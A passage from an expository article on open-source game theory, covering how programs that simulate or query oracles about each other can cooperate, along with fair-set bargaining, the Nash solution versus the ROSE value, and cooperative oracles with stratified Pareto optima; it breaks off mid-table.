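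A threshold of one half also appears when players adjust their behaviour gradually. In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) consider players who each control a number θ. Player 1's probability of cooperating rises with θ₁ + γθ₂, and player 2's with θ₂ + γθ₁, where γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour depends on the other's number. Each player repeatedly adjusts its own number to increase its own payoff. If they start near even odds of cooperating, they initially move towards cooperation when γ is above a threshold and towards defection when it is below. With the payoffs used here, their formula gives a threshold of exactly one half.

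This agrees with the result for NicerBot, whose response to the opponent has a slope of 1 − ε. In both cases, a selfish player has reason to cooperate when raising its own probability of cooperating raises the other player's by more than half as much. But something has to make the players respond to each other. When Todorov and colleagues let neural networks learn how strongly to respond to each other, starting from no response, the networks did not reliably learn to cooperate.

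### Which outcomes can simulation sustain?

Oesterheld's original method may never finish with three players. Suppose each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. Each simulation then usually starts two more, so the number of simulations tends to grow. With ε = 0.05, the process has only about a 5% chance of finishing.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solved this by letting one program pass random numbers to another as input. Each program receives an endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and looks for the first one below ε. That number's position in the sequence determines which round of an imaginary repeated game the program is in.

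For example, suppose ε is 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.60, 0.30, 0.02. The third number is the first below 0.05, so the program is in round three. It simulates all the players with the sequence starting at 0.02, which puts them in round one, and again with the sequence starting at 0.30, which puts them in round two. It then chooses its move using the full history of both rounds, which allows strategies such as grim trigger that need more than the last move. Simulated programs are always in earlier rounds, so the process stops. Many of the simulations are duplicates, and storing their results keeps the average running time finite.

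The results are strongest when all the programs receive the same random sequence. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation can then sustain any feasible payoffs, as long as each player gets strictly more than the others could hold them to. Programs like CliqueBot, which compare code, can achieve only slightly more than this, and they are sensitive to how each program is written. For simulation to work this way, the players must agree on a source of random numbers and on ε. If their values of ε differ, the programs still stop, but they no longer play a single repeated game. The programs may also have to punish any player who uses private random numbers, which could hide a defection.

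Without shared randomness, the same result holds whenever each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here has this form, because player 1's payoff, 2q − p, is the sum of 2q, which depends only on player 2, and −p, which depends only on player 1. So two players can sustain mutual cooperation by simulation alone. They can also sustain unfair outcomes, as programs that compare code can, so simulation doesn't guarantee cooperation.

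In other games, private randomness makes occasional cheating harder to deter. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then be greedy and keep everything, or be fair and return $4. If player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money when the simulated player is fair, player 2 does best by being greedy a quarter of the time. Player 1 then sends the money three times in four. Player 2 averages $3 when the money is sent and $2.25 overall, compared with $2 for always being fair.

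Player 1 can prevent this by simulating player 2 twice and sending the money only if player 2 is fair both times. Player 2 would then earn only about $1.69 by being greedy a quarter of the time, and no other rate of greed would earn it more than $2. This works because player 2's program can be fair without simulating anyone, so player 1 can run it any number of times. Cooper and colleagues show that their standard programs, which all simulate each other, can't sustain this outcome without shared randomness.

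Programs that learn about the others only by simulating them can't reach some outcomes. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects while the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If at least two hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third pirate does, but a single lawyer can't stop a defector.

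To deter pirate 1 with lawyers, the other two must hire them at the same time. But without shared randomness, each sees a different simulation of pirate 1, and neither simulation matches what pirate 1 actually does. Suppose pirate 1 defects three-quarters of the time, using private random numbers. Against Cooper and colleagues' standard programs, it can ensure that the other two detect defections independently, each with probability at most 3/4. Even if each hires a lawyer whenever it detects a defection, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages 10.75 instead of 10. Punishing by defecting doesn't work either, since pirate 1 still averages about 10.66.

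Another theorem rules out full cooperation among the pirates if they use simulation-based programs without shared randomness, given a mild condition about halting. With shared randomness, all players see the same simulated history, so the two pirates can act together and cooperation is possible.

### Predictions that include predictions

Garrabrant also complained that there was no obvious way to turn NicerBot into something like PrudentBot, and that NicerBot didn't look like the product of a general decision theory. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* responds to the first complaint with a model in which a prediction contains more than a single probability.

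Each player receives a string of Cs and Ds. The first letter is a random sample of what the opponent will do. The second is what the opponent has been told the player will do, the third is what the player has been told within that prediction, and so on. A string can end, which represents a player who receives no prediction.

The outcome of a match is found by having the players take turns. A player chosen at random goes first and receives an empty string. On each later turn, the player receives all the previous moves as its string, with the latest first. Each player's probability of cooperating is the proportion of the time that it cooperates in the long run. In the actual game no player receives a finite string, but the players' responses to short strings, including the empty one, determine how the sequence begins and therefore which fixed point it reaches.

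*ProbabilisticFairBot* cooperates if the string is empty and otherwise copies its first letter. This is the exact matcher with a starting rule added. Against a copy of itself, it starts with C and continues that way forever, so both cooperate. It never cooperates with higher probability than its opponent, so no opponent can exploit it.

*ProbabilisticPrudentBot* follows these rules, using the first that applies:

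1. If the string has at most one letter, defect.
2. If it has two or three letters, cooperate.
3. If it begins CDC, or is exactly CCCD or CCCDC, defect.
4. Otherwise, copy the first letter.

The table shows what happens when it goes first against CooperateBot.

| Move | Player | String | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ProbabilisticPrudentBot | empty | D |
| 2 | CooperateBot | D | C |
| 3 | ProbabilisticPrudentBot | CD | C |
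| 4 | CooperateBot | CCD | C |
| 5 | ProbabilisticPrudentBot | CCCD | D |
| 6 | CooperateBot | DCCCD | C |
| 7 | ProbabilisticPrudentBot | CDCCCD | D |

From then on, ProbabilisticPrudentBot's string always begins CDC, so it defects while CooperateBot cooperates. ProbabilisticPrudentBot gets 2 and CooperateBot gets −1.

The letters CDC mean that the opponent cooperated both before and immediately after a defection. ProbabilisticFairBot would never do this, because it answers D with D. The third rule therefore detects opponents that don't retaliate. When ProbabilisticPrudentBot plays a copy of itself, the sequence is DDCCCC… and both cooperate in the long run. It also cooperates with ProbabilisticFairBot, whichever goes first. On long strings it either copies the opponent's latest move or defects, so no opponent can exploit it.

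These agents behave like FairBot and PrudentBot, but they don't need proofs, and they avoid NicerBot's loss to DefectBot. However, they are as fragile as the exact matcher. If ProbabilisticFairBot plays a program that copies its moves 99% of the time and defects otherwise, that program eventually defects, ProbabilisticFairBot copies the defection, and both players then defect forever. A 1% change in one player's strategy therefore changes the outcome from full cooperation to full defection. Because a small change can have such a large effect, Garrabrant was unsure whether equilibria would always exist in games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma.

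A commenter on the post questioned whether the model was realistic. Real agents have no prediction oracle, so they would have to produce the predictions themselves by working out the long-run behaviour of both players. This can be impossible. For example, a strategy might cooperate only if a certain ordinary program halts in fewer steps than the length of the string. The strategy needs to read only a limited part of the string, but working out its long-run behaviour would mean determining whether the program ever halts, which no algorithm can do for every program.

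The commenter added that an opponent might act like ProbabilisticFairBot on every finite string but defect on an infinite one. To guard against this, agents would need proof that their opponents follow the rules of the model and look only a limited distance along the string. Two agents that each require this proof from the other would need Löb's theorem to get started, and they could then use the theorem to cooperate directly. The objection is less serious for a theory of ideal agents, which assumes an oracle anyway, but it means the model gives ordinary agents no clear way to avoid searching for proofs.

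### Can an agent avoid even a slight loss?

Garrabrant's agents avoid NicerBot's small loss because the model fixes how every sequence of predictions starts. A reflective oracle doesn't guarantee any such starting point, so it is still unknown whether there is an agent that cooperates with itself under every reflective oracle and that no opponent can exploit, even slightly.

CliqueBot meets both conditions, and so does FairBot if its limit on proof length is high enough. But CliqueBot works by comparing code and FairBot by searching for proofs, and neither uses the oracle. The question is whether an agent can meet both conditions by relying on the oracle's predictions.

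An agent that responds only to the probability that its opponent will cooperate can't both avoid any loss to DefectBot and guarantee cooperation with a copy of itself. To avoid any loss to DefectBot, it must defect for certain when that probability is 0. If the oracle then predicts that two copies will both defect, both do so and the prediction is correct. NicerBot rules out this fixed point only by sometimes cooperating with an opponent that is sure to defect.

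The agent could also check how its opponent treats other programs, as PrudentBot does. That may not help, because an opponent could behave exactly like the agent towards every other program and defect only against the agent itself. If the oracle predicted that the agent would defect against its own copy, it would give the same answers about the copy as about this impostor. The agent has to defect against the impostor, so it would defect against the copy too. An agent that met both conditions would therefore seem to need information about its opponent beyond how it behaves, and nobody has shown how to provide this without going back to comparing code or searching for proofs.

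## Agents that refuse outcomes they consider exploitative

NicerBot cooperates by copying its opponent, which makes sense in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in every game. Stuart Armstrong designed a more general agent that queries a reflective oracle about how both players will behave, then looks for a change that would benefit both.

### Small steps that help both players

Armstrong's first agent works as follows:

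1. Ask the oracle how likely each player, including the agent itself, is to take each action, to within a small error δ.
2. Check whether both players would gain if each shifted slightly towards some particular action.
3. If so, take that action with a small probability ε, and otherwise act according to the probabilities from step 1.
4. If not, just act according to those probabilities.

The error δ has to be much smaller than ε, or the agent's shift could be lost in the error.

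In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the agent is predicted to cooperate with probability p and its opponent with probability q. If both are below 1, raising them by the same small amount helps both players. The agent therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, which is more than p, so the prediction is wrong and p and q can't be a fixed point. Apart from small errors, the only fixed points are the Pareto optimal outcomes, in which at least one player is certain to cooperate.

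Some fixed points are bad for the agent. Against DefectBot, both players would still gain if both cooperated a little more, so the agent raises its probability of cooperating, p, even though DefectBot never cooperates. The only fixed point is p = 1, where the agent always cooperates and loses 1.

Armstrong's second version has a minimum acceptable payoff, which is the most it can guarantee itself (0 in this game). If the oracle's probabilities would clearly give it less, it defects. Against DefectBot its payoff is −p, so it defects if p is noticeably above 0 and shifts towards cooperation if p is 0. The oracle balances these two responses by randomizing, so the agent cooperates with a probability of about δ.

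Two copies of this version still reach a Pareto optimal outcome. Neither can expect less than 0, because it would then defect, and a defector always gets at least 0. Both payoffs are therefore acceptable, so both agents make any small change that would help both, which again rules out every outcome that isn't Pareto optimal. The remaining outcomes range from payoffs of 0 and 1.5, through 1 and 1, to 1.5 and 0. The oracle determines which one occurs, so one copy may get all the benefit.

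### Greedier agents

A higher minimum helps against some opponents. For example, an agent that insists on at least 1.2 would defect against Armstrong's first version if it expected less. The first version would then always cooperate and give it 2, so the agent can't consistently expect less than 1.2.

The same agent does badly against a copy of itself. The two payoffs add up to p + q, which is at most 2, so at least one copy expects less than 1.2 and defects. The other copy then gets at most 0, so it defects too. A minimum of 0.5 can also lead to mutual defection, even though both copies could get that much by cooperating. If the oracle predicts mutual defection, each copy expects 0, which is below its minimum, so both defect and the prediction is correct.

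To avoid this, Armstrong replaced the fixed minimum with a region of acceptable payoffs that includes mutual defection. For example, an agent might insist on getting at least half as much as its opponent. Two such agents can cooperate, and either can cooperate with a greedier agent that insists on 1.5 times its opponent's payoff. But two of the greedier agents defect against each other, because they can't each get 1.5 times the other's payoff unless both get 0. Armstrong saw that making an agent do better against some opponents generally makes it do worse against others.

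### Stag Hunt and shared randomness

Looking for small improvements can fail even when the players' interests coincide. In Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does. If both choose stag, each gets 4, but a hunter who chooses stag alone gets 0.

Suppose both agents always hunt hare, and each considers hunting stag 1% of the time. They would rarely choose stag at the same time, so each would average about 2.97 instead of 3. The small step makes both worse off, so Armstrong's agents may keep hunting hare. Small joint steps towards stag help only when both already hunt stag more than 3/8 of the time, or one does so more than 3/4 of the time.

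An agent could raise its own probability of hunting stag to 3/8 regardless, and two such agents would then reach the better outcome. To reach that outcome with an agent of the original kind, it would have to raise the probability to 3/4. But at 3/4, it would average 0.75 instead of 3 against an opponent that always hunted hare.

Shared randomness, meaning a random signal that both players see before they choose, solves the problem. They can then switch to stag on the same 1% of occasions, and each averages 3.01. Every small coordinated switch toward stag helps both players, so hunting hare is no longer a fixed point.

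A shared signal also makes new outcomes possible. For example, the two friends choosing between the theatre and the cinema get 2 and 1 if they both go to the theatre, and 1 and 2 if they both go to the cinema. If they randomize separately, the highest equal average they can reach is 0.75 each, but if they both follow a single coin toss, each averages 1.5. Armstrong's final version uses such a signal to reach outcomes that are Pareto optimal even when averages like these count as possible outcomes.

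### Fair sets

Garrabrant's *Cooperative Oracles* generalizes this approach, and Armstrong commented that it was a proper version of what he had been trying to do. Each player has a *fair set*, the outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited, though it may still be exploiting another player.

Let r be an outcome, which lists a strategy for every player, and let rᵢ be player i's strategy in it. Player i has a rule fᵢ that assigns to each outcome r a set of strategies for player i. This rule must satisfy the conditions of Kakutani's theorem, which also underlies reflective oracles. The fair set is

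Fᵢ = {r : rᵢ is in fᵢ(r)}.

So whatever the others do, player i must have some response that it would accept, and what it accepts can't change too abruptly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can insist on getting at least 0, because defecting always achieves it, but not at least 1.2, because no response to a defector achieves that. The definition therefore excludes the agents that caused trouble by setting a high fixed minimum.

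The bargaining procedure takes the set F of outcomes that belong to every player's fair set, and picks one that is Pareto optimal within F. Garrabrant proves that such an outcome always exists:

1. Combine the players' rules into a single rule f, which assigns to r every outcome whose strategies come from f₁(r), f₂(r) and so on. It also satisfies Kakutani's conditions.
2. By the theorem, some r belongs to f(r). Each rᵢ is then in fᵢ(r), so r is in every fair set, and F is not empty.
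3. Because the graphs are closed, F includes its own edges. Player 1's utility is continuous, so it reaches a maximum somewhere in F.
4. Keep only the outcomes where it does. Among those, keep the ones that are best for player 2, and so on through all the players.
5. Any outcome that remains is Pareto optimal in F. An alternative at least as good for everyone would have survived every step too, so it could not be better for anyone.

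The proof favours player 1 only to show that a suitable outcome exists. The procedure may choose any Pareto optimal outcome in F. Only the players should count when judging Pareto optimality, since including a spectator who wants both of them to do badly would make every outcome with p = q Pareto optimal in the first example below.

F may contain only a poor outcome. For example, a player can use the rule "I must get at least 1.5 times what you get", which for player 1 means that p can be at most 7q/8. If both players use this rule, F contains only mutual defection.

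In Garrabrant's first example, each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma considers an outcome exploitative if the other player gets more. Player 1's fair set is p ≤ q and player 2's is q ≤ p. For both players, the rule f can return the smaller of p and q. The two sets overlap where p = q, and the best of these outcomes for both players is full cooperation.

In another example, player 1 has the same fair set, but player 2 is CooperateBot, which accepts any outcome in which it cooperates. F then contains every outcome with q = 1, and all of them are Pareto optimal. The procedure might choose mutual cooperation, or it might let player 1 exploit CooperateBot by defecting. A reader suggested repeating the procedure on the remaining outcomes. Garrabrant replied that this wouldn't work, because players could originally rule out outcomes through their own actions but can no longer do so once the choice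 is restricted to Pareto optimal outcomes.

### When players disagree about what is fair

Garrabrant was formalizing an idea that Yudkowsky (2013) had proposed in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Suppose two agents that can read each other's code play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each gets 12 in total if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One agent offers a deal in which it defects once and the other never does, which would give the proposer 14 and the other agent 9. Yudkowsky argues that the other agent should refuse, even though 9 is better than 8, because if it is known to accept, nobody will offer it anything better.

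An agent that refuses every unfair deal misses gains when the other agent honestly has a different idea of fairness. If an equal split gives each agent 12, the other agent might still think that 13 for itself and 11 for its partner is fair. Agreeing to this would reward it for the claim. A deal that gives it 11 and its partner 10 would not, because it gets less than 12, and both agents still do better than the 8 they would get without a deal. Yudkowsky's rule is therefore to accept a deal that seems unfair only if the other side also does worse than under the fair deal.

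Garrabrant's remaining example applies this rule to the one-shot game. Each player thinks that it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. These demands are incompatible. Each player will accept less than 1.1, but for every unit it gives up, the other's payoff must fall at least 0.1 below 0.8. For player 1, this condition is

0.8 − U₂ ≥ 0.1(1.1 − U₁), or U₂ ≤ 0.69 + 0.1U₁.

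Player 2's condition is U₁ ≤ 0.69 + 0.1U₂. The highest payoffs that satisfy both players' conditions are equal. If each payoff is u, then u = 0.69 + 0.1u, which gives u = 0.69/0.9 = 23/30, or about 0.77. Each player's payoff is p when p = q, so each cooperates with probability 23/30.

Player 2 would get 0.8 by accepting player 1's terms, so it loses about 0.03 by insisting on 1.1. It loses a similar amount against a more reasonable opponent. Suppose player 1 instead thinks that 1 each is fair and applies the same penalty, so that U₂ can be at most 0.9 + 0.1U₁. Player 2 then gets about 0.98 by claiming 1.1, but would get 1 by agreeing to the equal split. Player 1 loses more and gets only about 0.79, but player 2 still has no reason to overclaim.

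Garrabrant's rule doesn't require player 1 to get at least what mutual defection would give it. Against DefectBot, player 1 could cooperate up to a third of the time and still count the outcome as fair, since DefectBot would get about 0.66, which is less than 0.8. Yudkowsky's definition includes a second condition for failed bargaining, that the agent does worse than the Nash equilibrium only if its opponent does too. Adding a minimum payoff of 0 to the fair set fixes this without changing the compromise of 0.77.

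Armstrong suggested dropping the extra penalty, so that each player only prevents the other from getting more than it thinks the other deserves. In the example, both would get 0.8 instead of 0.77. But player 2 would get 0.8 however much it claimed, so it would lose nothing by overclaiming. One commenter thought the penalty would be unnecessary between agents who could fully trust each other's algorithms, but another pointed out that when a player is exactly indifferent, the slightest malice or error can decide what it does.

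The penalty can also deter overclaiming when some players give in. Suppose most opponents consider 1 each fair and apply the 0.1 penalty, while the rest accept any claim of 1.1. A player who claims 1.1 instead of 1 gains 0.1 against each opponent who gives in and loses about 0.02 against each of the others, so overclaiming raises the player's average payoff only if more than about 17% give in. With no penalty, it would do so if anyone gave in. A steeper penalty is a better deterrent, but it wastes more when players honestly disagree about what is fair.

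### The Ultimatum Game

The same idea applies when only one player makes an offer. In the Ultimatum Game, player A proposes how to divide $100 and player B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, both get nothing. If B accepts any positive amount, A can keep almost everything. But if A always gives B whatever B demands, B can get $90 by refusing anything less. If each holds out for $90, both get nothing.

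Suppose B considers $50 fair. B could refuse every lower offer, but would then get nothing from an A who honestly believes in a 60/40 split. Instead, B can refuse an offer of x dollars, where x is below 50, with probability

(50 − x)/(100 − x).

B refuses an offer of $40 with probability 1/6. A keeps $60 five times in six, for an average of $50, and B averages about $33.30. In general, B accepts an offer of x dollars with probability 50/(100 − x), so A averages exactly $50 however little it offers.

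A therefore gains nothing by offering less than $50, but loses nothing either. To make overclaiming costly, B can multiply the chance of refusal by a number y slightly above 1. A's average is then

50 − (y − 1)(50 − x).

If y is 1.1, A loses an average of 10 cents for every dollar it offers below $50. If A offers $40, it earns $49 on average and B earns about $32.70. B bears most of the loss, but A still does best by offering $50.

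People behave somewhat like this. Yudkowsky's page *Ultimatum Game* summarizes experiments in which people offered a share of $10 almost always accept $5 and are more likely to refuse the further an offer falls below that. The experiments don't show that people use the formula or refuse for the same reason as these agents.

The policy works only if refusal leaves the other side worse off. A buyer who can take the same unfair offer to the shop next door loses little when one seller refuses. The other side must also know about the policy before committing to a demand. In the discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026, one reader argued that smart agents could solve the problem with probabilistic refusals. The agenda's author replied that another player might expect a different policy and commit to an aggressive demand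 in advance. The refusals would then come too late to deter the demand, and both players would lose.

It also isn't obvious that self-interested players would adopt such a policy. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024), in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, note that Yudkowsky doesn't prove they would. They propose that players, whatever their initial strategies, agree to renegotiate if their demands conflict. This guarantees each player at least what it would get from its least preferred Pareto optimal outcome. Each player has reason to agree, provided it doesn't expect the others to bargain more aggressively as a result.

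The guarantee is valuable when failure to agree would be worse than giving in completely, as in a war that destroys both sides. It doesn't help in the Ultimatum Game, where a player gets nothing in either case. More rounds of renegotiation may not help much. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) gives an example in which each player does best by making tiny concessions while it waits for the other to give way.

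### Where the fair point comes from

All of these policies need a fair outcome to start from, and Yudkowsky assumed that one was available. Comparing the players' payoffs directly doesn't work in general, because utilities have no common unit. Multiplying all of player 2's payoffs by ten would change which outcomes give both players equal payoffs, even though player 2's preferences would stay the same.

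The Nash bargaining solution avoids this problem. Let d₁ and d₂ be what the players get if they fail to agree. The solution is the feasible outcome that maximizes

(U₁ − d₁)(U₂ − d₂).

Multiplying player 2's payoffs by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same outcome still has the largest product. John Nash proved that maximizing this product is the only rule that always picks a Pareto optimal outcome, doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities, treats the players symmetrically and is unaffected by removing options it wouldn't have picked. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, with mutual defection as the result of disagreement, the Nash solution is mutual cooperation.

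Players who accept different conditions may prefer a different rule. Van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, tried to settle this by having players bargain over the rules themselves. Each player names a rule, and the procedure repeatedly removes outcomes that give a player more than its own rule would. Choosing Nash's rule is then an equilibrium. But Naeve-Steinweg (1999) showed that this procedure can lead to outcomes that aren't Pareto optimal, and proposed a modified procedure that still favours Nash's rule. Players would also have to agree on which procedure to use.

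A more serious problem is that the Nash solution rewards threats. Suppose player 2 chooses between two projects. Project X earns player 2 $41 and player 1 nothing, while project Y earns player 2 $30 and player 1 $40. Player 1 can only offer payments. Without a deal, player 2 chooses X. Project Y produces $29 more in total, and the Nash solution splits this gain equally. Now suppose player 2 can also destroy $100 of player 1's money at no cost, and threatens to do so unless they reach a deal. The gain from agreement rises to $129, and player 2's half rises from $14.50 to $64.50.

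In 2022, a writer using the name Diffractor proposed the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value to try to remove this incentive. One player goes first and gives the other just enough to make it cooperate, assuming that the other would otherwise do what is best for itself. The second player then offers any further improvement, guarantees the first player what it had already secured, and keeps the rest. Each player's ROSE value is its average payoff over the two possible orders.

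In this example the order makes no difference. Player 2 would get $41 on its own, so player 1 pays it $11 to choose Y. The threat has no effect because player 2 gains nothing by carrying it out.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution, no threat | $14.50 | $55.50 |
| Nash solution, with threat | −$35.50 | $105.50 |
| ROSE value, with or without threat | $29 | $41 |

The ROSE value can seem unfair in other ways. A commenter imagined a baker who has already baked a loaf and can only hand it over or throw it away. Under the ROSE value, the customer needs to pay only one cent, however much the loaf is worth. If the sale instead requires both to agree on a price, the ROSE value splits the gain equally, so the price depends on how one describes the game. The commenter noted that a customer who wanted bread could agree before the baking to cover the baker's costs.

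Some threats still work against it. A player may be able to spoil all of the other player's options except the one the threatener prefers. Diffractor found that such conditional threats can benefit the threatener, although the benefit depends on what the threatener gains from its preferred outcome, not on how much harm it threatens. Some bargaining games also have several ROSE solutions, so the players must also negotiate which one to use. Diffractor's one satisfying proof that the ROSE value is the only reasonable answer covers just the simple case in which one player can do nothing but pay. It is also unknown whether either the ROSE value or the Nash solution would follow from more basic assumptions about how agents decide.

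Macé and colleagues point out that Diffractor's proposal doesn't address how players would coordinate on a bargaining solution. Suppose that, in the example without the threat, player 1 uses the ROSE value and player 2 uses the Nash solution. If each stops the other from getting more than its own rule allows, player 1 gets $14.50 and player 2 gets $41. They lose half of the $29 they could have gained, although each follows a reasonable idea of fairness.

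## Cooperative oracles: selecting the outcome that is best for those involved

A bargaining rule such as the Nash solution applies to a fixed list of players, and someone has to carry it out. With cooperative oracles, the oracle that the agents already consult also chooses the outcome. Garrabrant introduced the idea in 2017 in *Cooperative Oracles* and developed it with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon.

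Wyeth and colleagues describe a reflective oracle as selecting a "commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about each other, but this fixed point need not be a good one. Garrabrant proposes using a cooperative oracle, a reflective oracle that selects a fixed point that is Pareto optimal for the players involved.

Each program still does what its code specifies, and the oracle's answers about it must still be correct, so the oracle can only choose among sets of answers that would all come true if it gave them. It cannot make DefectBot cooperate, or get an exact matcher to cooperate with DefectBot by falsely predicting that DefectBot will cooperate.

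### Two exact matchers

Two exact matchers, which each ask the oracle about a random threshold, can cooperate with any shared probability p. To check that an oracle exists for each value of p, suppose that the oracle answers questions about both matchers as follows:

- If the threshold is below p, it answers yes.
- If the threshold is above p, it answers no.

Each matcher then cooperates with probability p, so the answers are correct. The oracle also has to answer questions about every other program. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one can fix an oracle's answers to some questions and still find correct answers to all the others. So there is a complete reflective oracle with p = 0.3, which gives each matcher a payoff of 0.3, and another with p = 1, which gives each matcher 1.

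A cooperative oracle must have p = 1, because any lower value leaves both matchers worse off. Selecting this oracle doesn't change either matcher's code or give either one a false answer.

With such an oracle, the exact matcher cooperates with its copy and avoids NicerBot's small loss to DefectBot. Unlike NicerBot, however, it depends on having the right oracle.

### Why ordinary Pareto optimality selects nothing

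Requiring a Pareto optimal fixed point would be enough if the two matchers were the only players. But a single oracle answers questions about all programs, without being given which ones are playing a game together. Garrabrant therefore treats every program as a player with a utility function, which the program's designer might write as a comment in the code.

In a later version, each player is a pair of programs. One chooses the player's move, and the other outputs 1 with a probability equal to the player's utility, which lies between 0 and 1. Both can use the oracle, but the utility program must stop with probability 1 whichever oracle it uses.

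For every player of this kind, there is another whose utility program swaps the outputs 0 and 1, so if the first player's utility is u, the second's is 1 − u. Any change of oracle that helps one of them hurts the other. Every reflective oracle is therefore Pareto optimal, and requiring Pareto optimality does not rule any of them out.

A single hostile spectator is enough to cause the problem. Suppose the two matchers are prisoners, and a jailer wants them to serve as much time as possible. The jailer has no moves, and its utility is −U₁ − U₂.

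If both prisoners cooperate with probability p, each gets p and the jailer gets −2p. Raising p helps the prisoners but hurts the jailer, so with the jailer included, every fixed point from p = 0 to p = 1 is Pareto optimal.

### Leaving out the spectators

The remedy is to count only the players that a game depends on. As before, one player depends on another if it asks the oracle about that player, directly or through a chain of questions, but questions from a player's utility program now count too. Each player also counts as depending on itself. The two prisoners depend on each other, and the jailer depends on both, but neither prisoner depends on the jailer.

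Let F be the set of outcomes that belong to every player's fair set, which for the two matchers means the outcomes with p = q. An outcome r′ in F is a *stratified Pareto improvement* on r for player i if:

1. Player i is better off in r′ than in r.
2. No player that i depends on is worse off.
3. Every player that doesn't depend on i uses the same strategy in both outcomes.

An outcome is a *stratified Pareto optimum* if F contains no stratified Pareto improvement on it for any player.

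The table applies the definition to a move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, taking prisoner 1 as player i. It also includes two drivers playing an unrelated game.

| Player | Relation to prisoner 1 | Requirement | Change in payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner 1 | the same player | must gain | 0 to 1 |
| Prisoner 2 | each depends on the other | must not lose | 0 to 1 |
| Jailer | depends on prisoner 1, but not the reverse | none | 0 to −2 |
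| Drivers | neither depends on the other | must not change strategy | none |

The move meets every requirement, so mutual defection is not a stratified Pareto optimum. The same reasoning rules out every other fixed point with p below 1.

The jailer can't use the definition to go back to mutual defection. That would make the jailer better off, but the jailer depends on the prisoners, who would both be worse off. The prisoners would also have to change their strategies, although they don't depend on the jailer. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only stratified Pareto optimum.

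A commenter objected that the definition of a stratified Pareto improvement doesn't weaken the usual definition of a Pareto improvement. The commenter argued that there are too many Pareto optimal outcomes, so more changes should count as improvements. But the definition forbids any loss to players that i depends on and any effect on players that don't depend on i. If these two requirements covered every player, every stratified Pareto improvement would also be an ordinary one.

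This argument fails in the jailer example. The jailer depends on prisoner 1, but prisoner 1 doesn't depend on the jailer, so neither requirement applies. The move to mutual cooperation is a stratified Pareto improvement but not an ordinary one, because it makes the jailer worse off. The commenter later withdrew the argument.

The commenter had also suggested dropping the requirement that unrelated players keep their strategies. That requirement is meant to stop an oracle from improving one game at the expense of another. Without it, a change that helped the prisoners would count as an improvement even if it made the two drivers crash. The requirement also rules out a change that would help both pairs at once, but this does little harm because one can improve the two games separately.

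This way of separating participants from spectators is crude, since a jailer with even a trivial influence on the prisoners' payoffs would count as a participant.

### Settling self-contained groups first

With finitely many players, a stratified Pareto optimum always exists. The proof constructs one by settling the players' strategies a group at a time:

1. Put two players in the same group if each depends on the other. If one group depends on another, the second can't depend on the first, or they would be a single group. Since there are finitely many groups, at least one depends on nobody outside itself.
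2. Take a group like this. Its members' payoffs and fair sets involve only their own strategies, so the earlier proof for fair sets applies to the group as if it were a complete game. It gives an outcome that all the members accept and that is Pareto optimal for them.
3. Fix these strategies and treat them as constants. Some other group now depends only on itself and on players whose strategies are already fixed.
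4. Repeat until every group has its strategies.

In the example, the prisoners form a self-contained group, and their only Pareto optimal outcome is mutual cooperation. The jailer comes next but has no choice to make. If the jailer had to decide whether to hire a second guard, and wanted one only if the prisoners were going to defect, the jailer would take their cooperation as given and not hire one.

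The result can't be improved. Suppose some alternative were a stratified Pareto improvement for player i. The groups that i's group depends on don't depend on i, so their strategies would have to stay the same. Within i's own group, i would gain and nobody would lose. But the construction gave that group a Pareto optimal outcome for those fixed strategies, so no such alternative exists.

The order matters when the first group has several Pareto optimal outcomes. Players in later groups may care a lot about which one that group gets, but their preferences don't count, even for breaking ties.

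### A chain with no first player

There are infinitely many programs, and dependence among them can go back forever. For example, each program in a series might query the oracle about the one before it, with no first program. The construction then has no group to start with, and a stratified Pareto optimum may not exist.

Garrabrant and his collaborators' counterexample has one player for every whole number, including the negative ones. Player i outputs 1 with probability rᵢ, and this probability is also its payoff. What player i accepts depends on the player before it:

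- If rᵢ₋₁ is 0, player i accepts any value of rᵢ.
- If rᵢ₋₁ is positive, player i accepts only half of it, rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁/2.

The probabilities can't all be positive, because they would double at each step back along the chain and eventually exceed 1. So either every probability is 0, or there is a first positive one and each later probability is half the one before.

In both cases, some player and the one before it both have probability 0. An alternative outcome gives the later of the two a probability of 1, the next player 1/2, the next 1/4 and so on. That player gains, and nobody before it is affected. Some later players may lose, but it doesn't depend on them. The alternative is therefore a stratified Pareto improvement, and since every outcome allows one, no outcome is a stratified Pareto optimum. If the chain had a first player, that player could output 1 with certainty, and the difficulty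 would disappear.

The solution is to accept outcomes that are limits of optimal ones. An outcome is an *almost stratified Pareto optimum* for a player if there are outcomes arbitrarily close to it with no stratified Pareto improvement for that player. An outcome that is itself optimal for the player also counts. The table shows a sequence of outcomes in which the first positive probability moves further and further back.

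| First positive player | r₋₃ | r₋₂ | r₋₁ | r₀ | r₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
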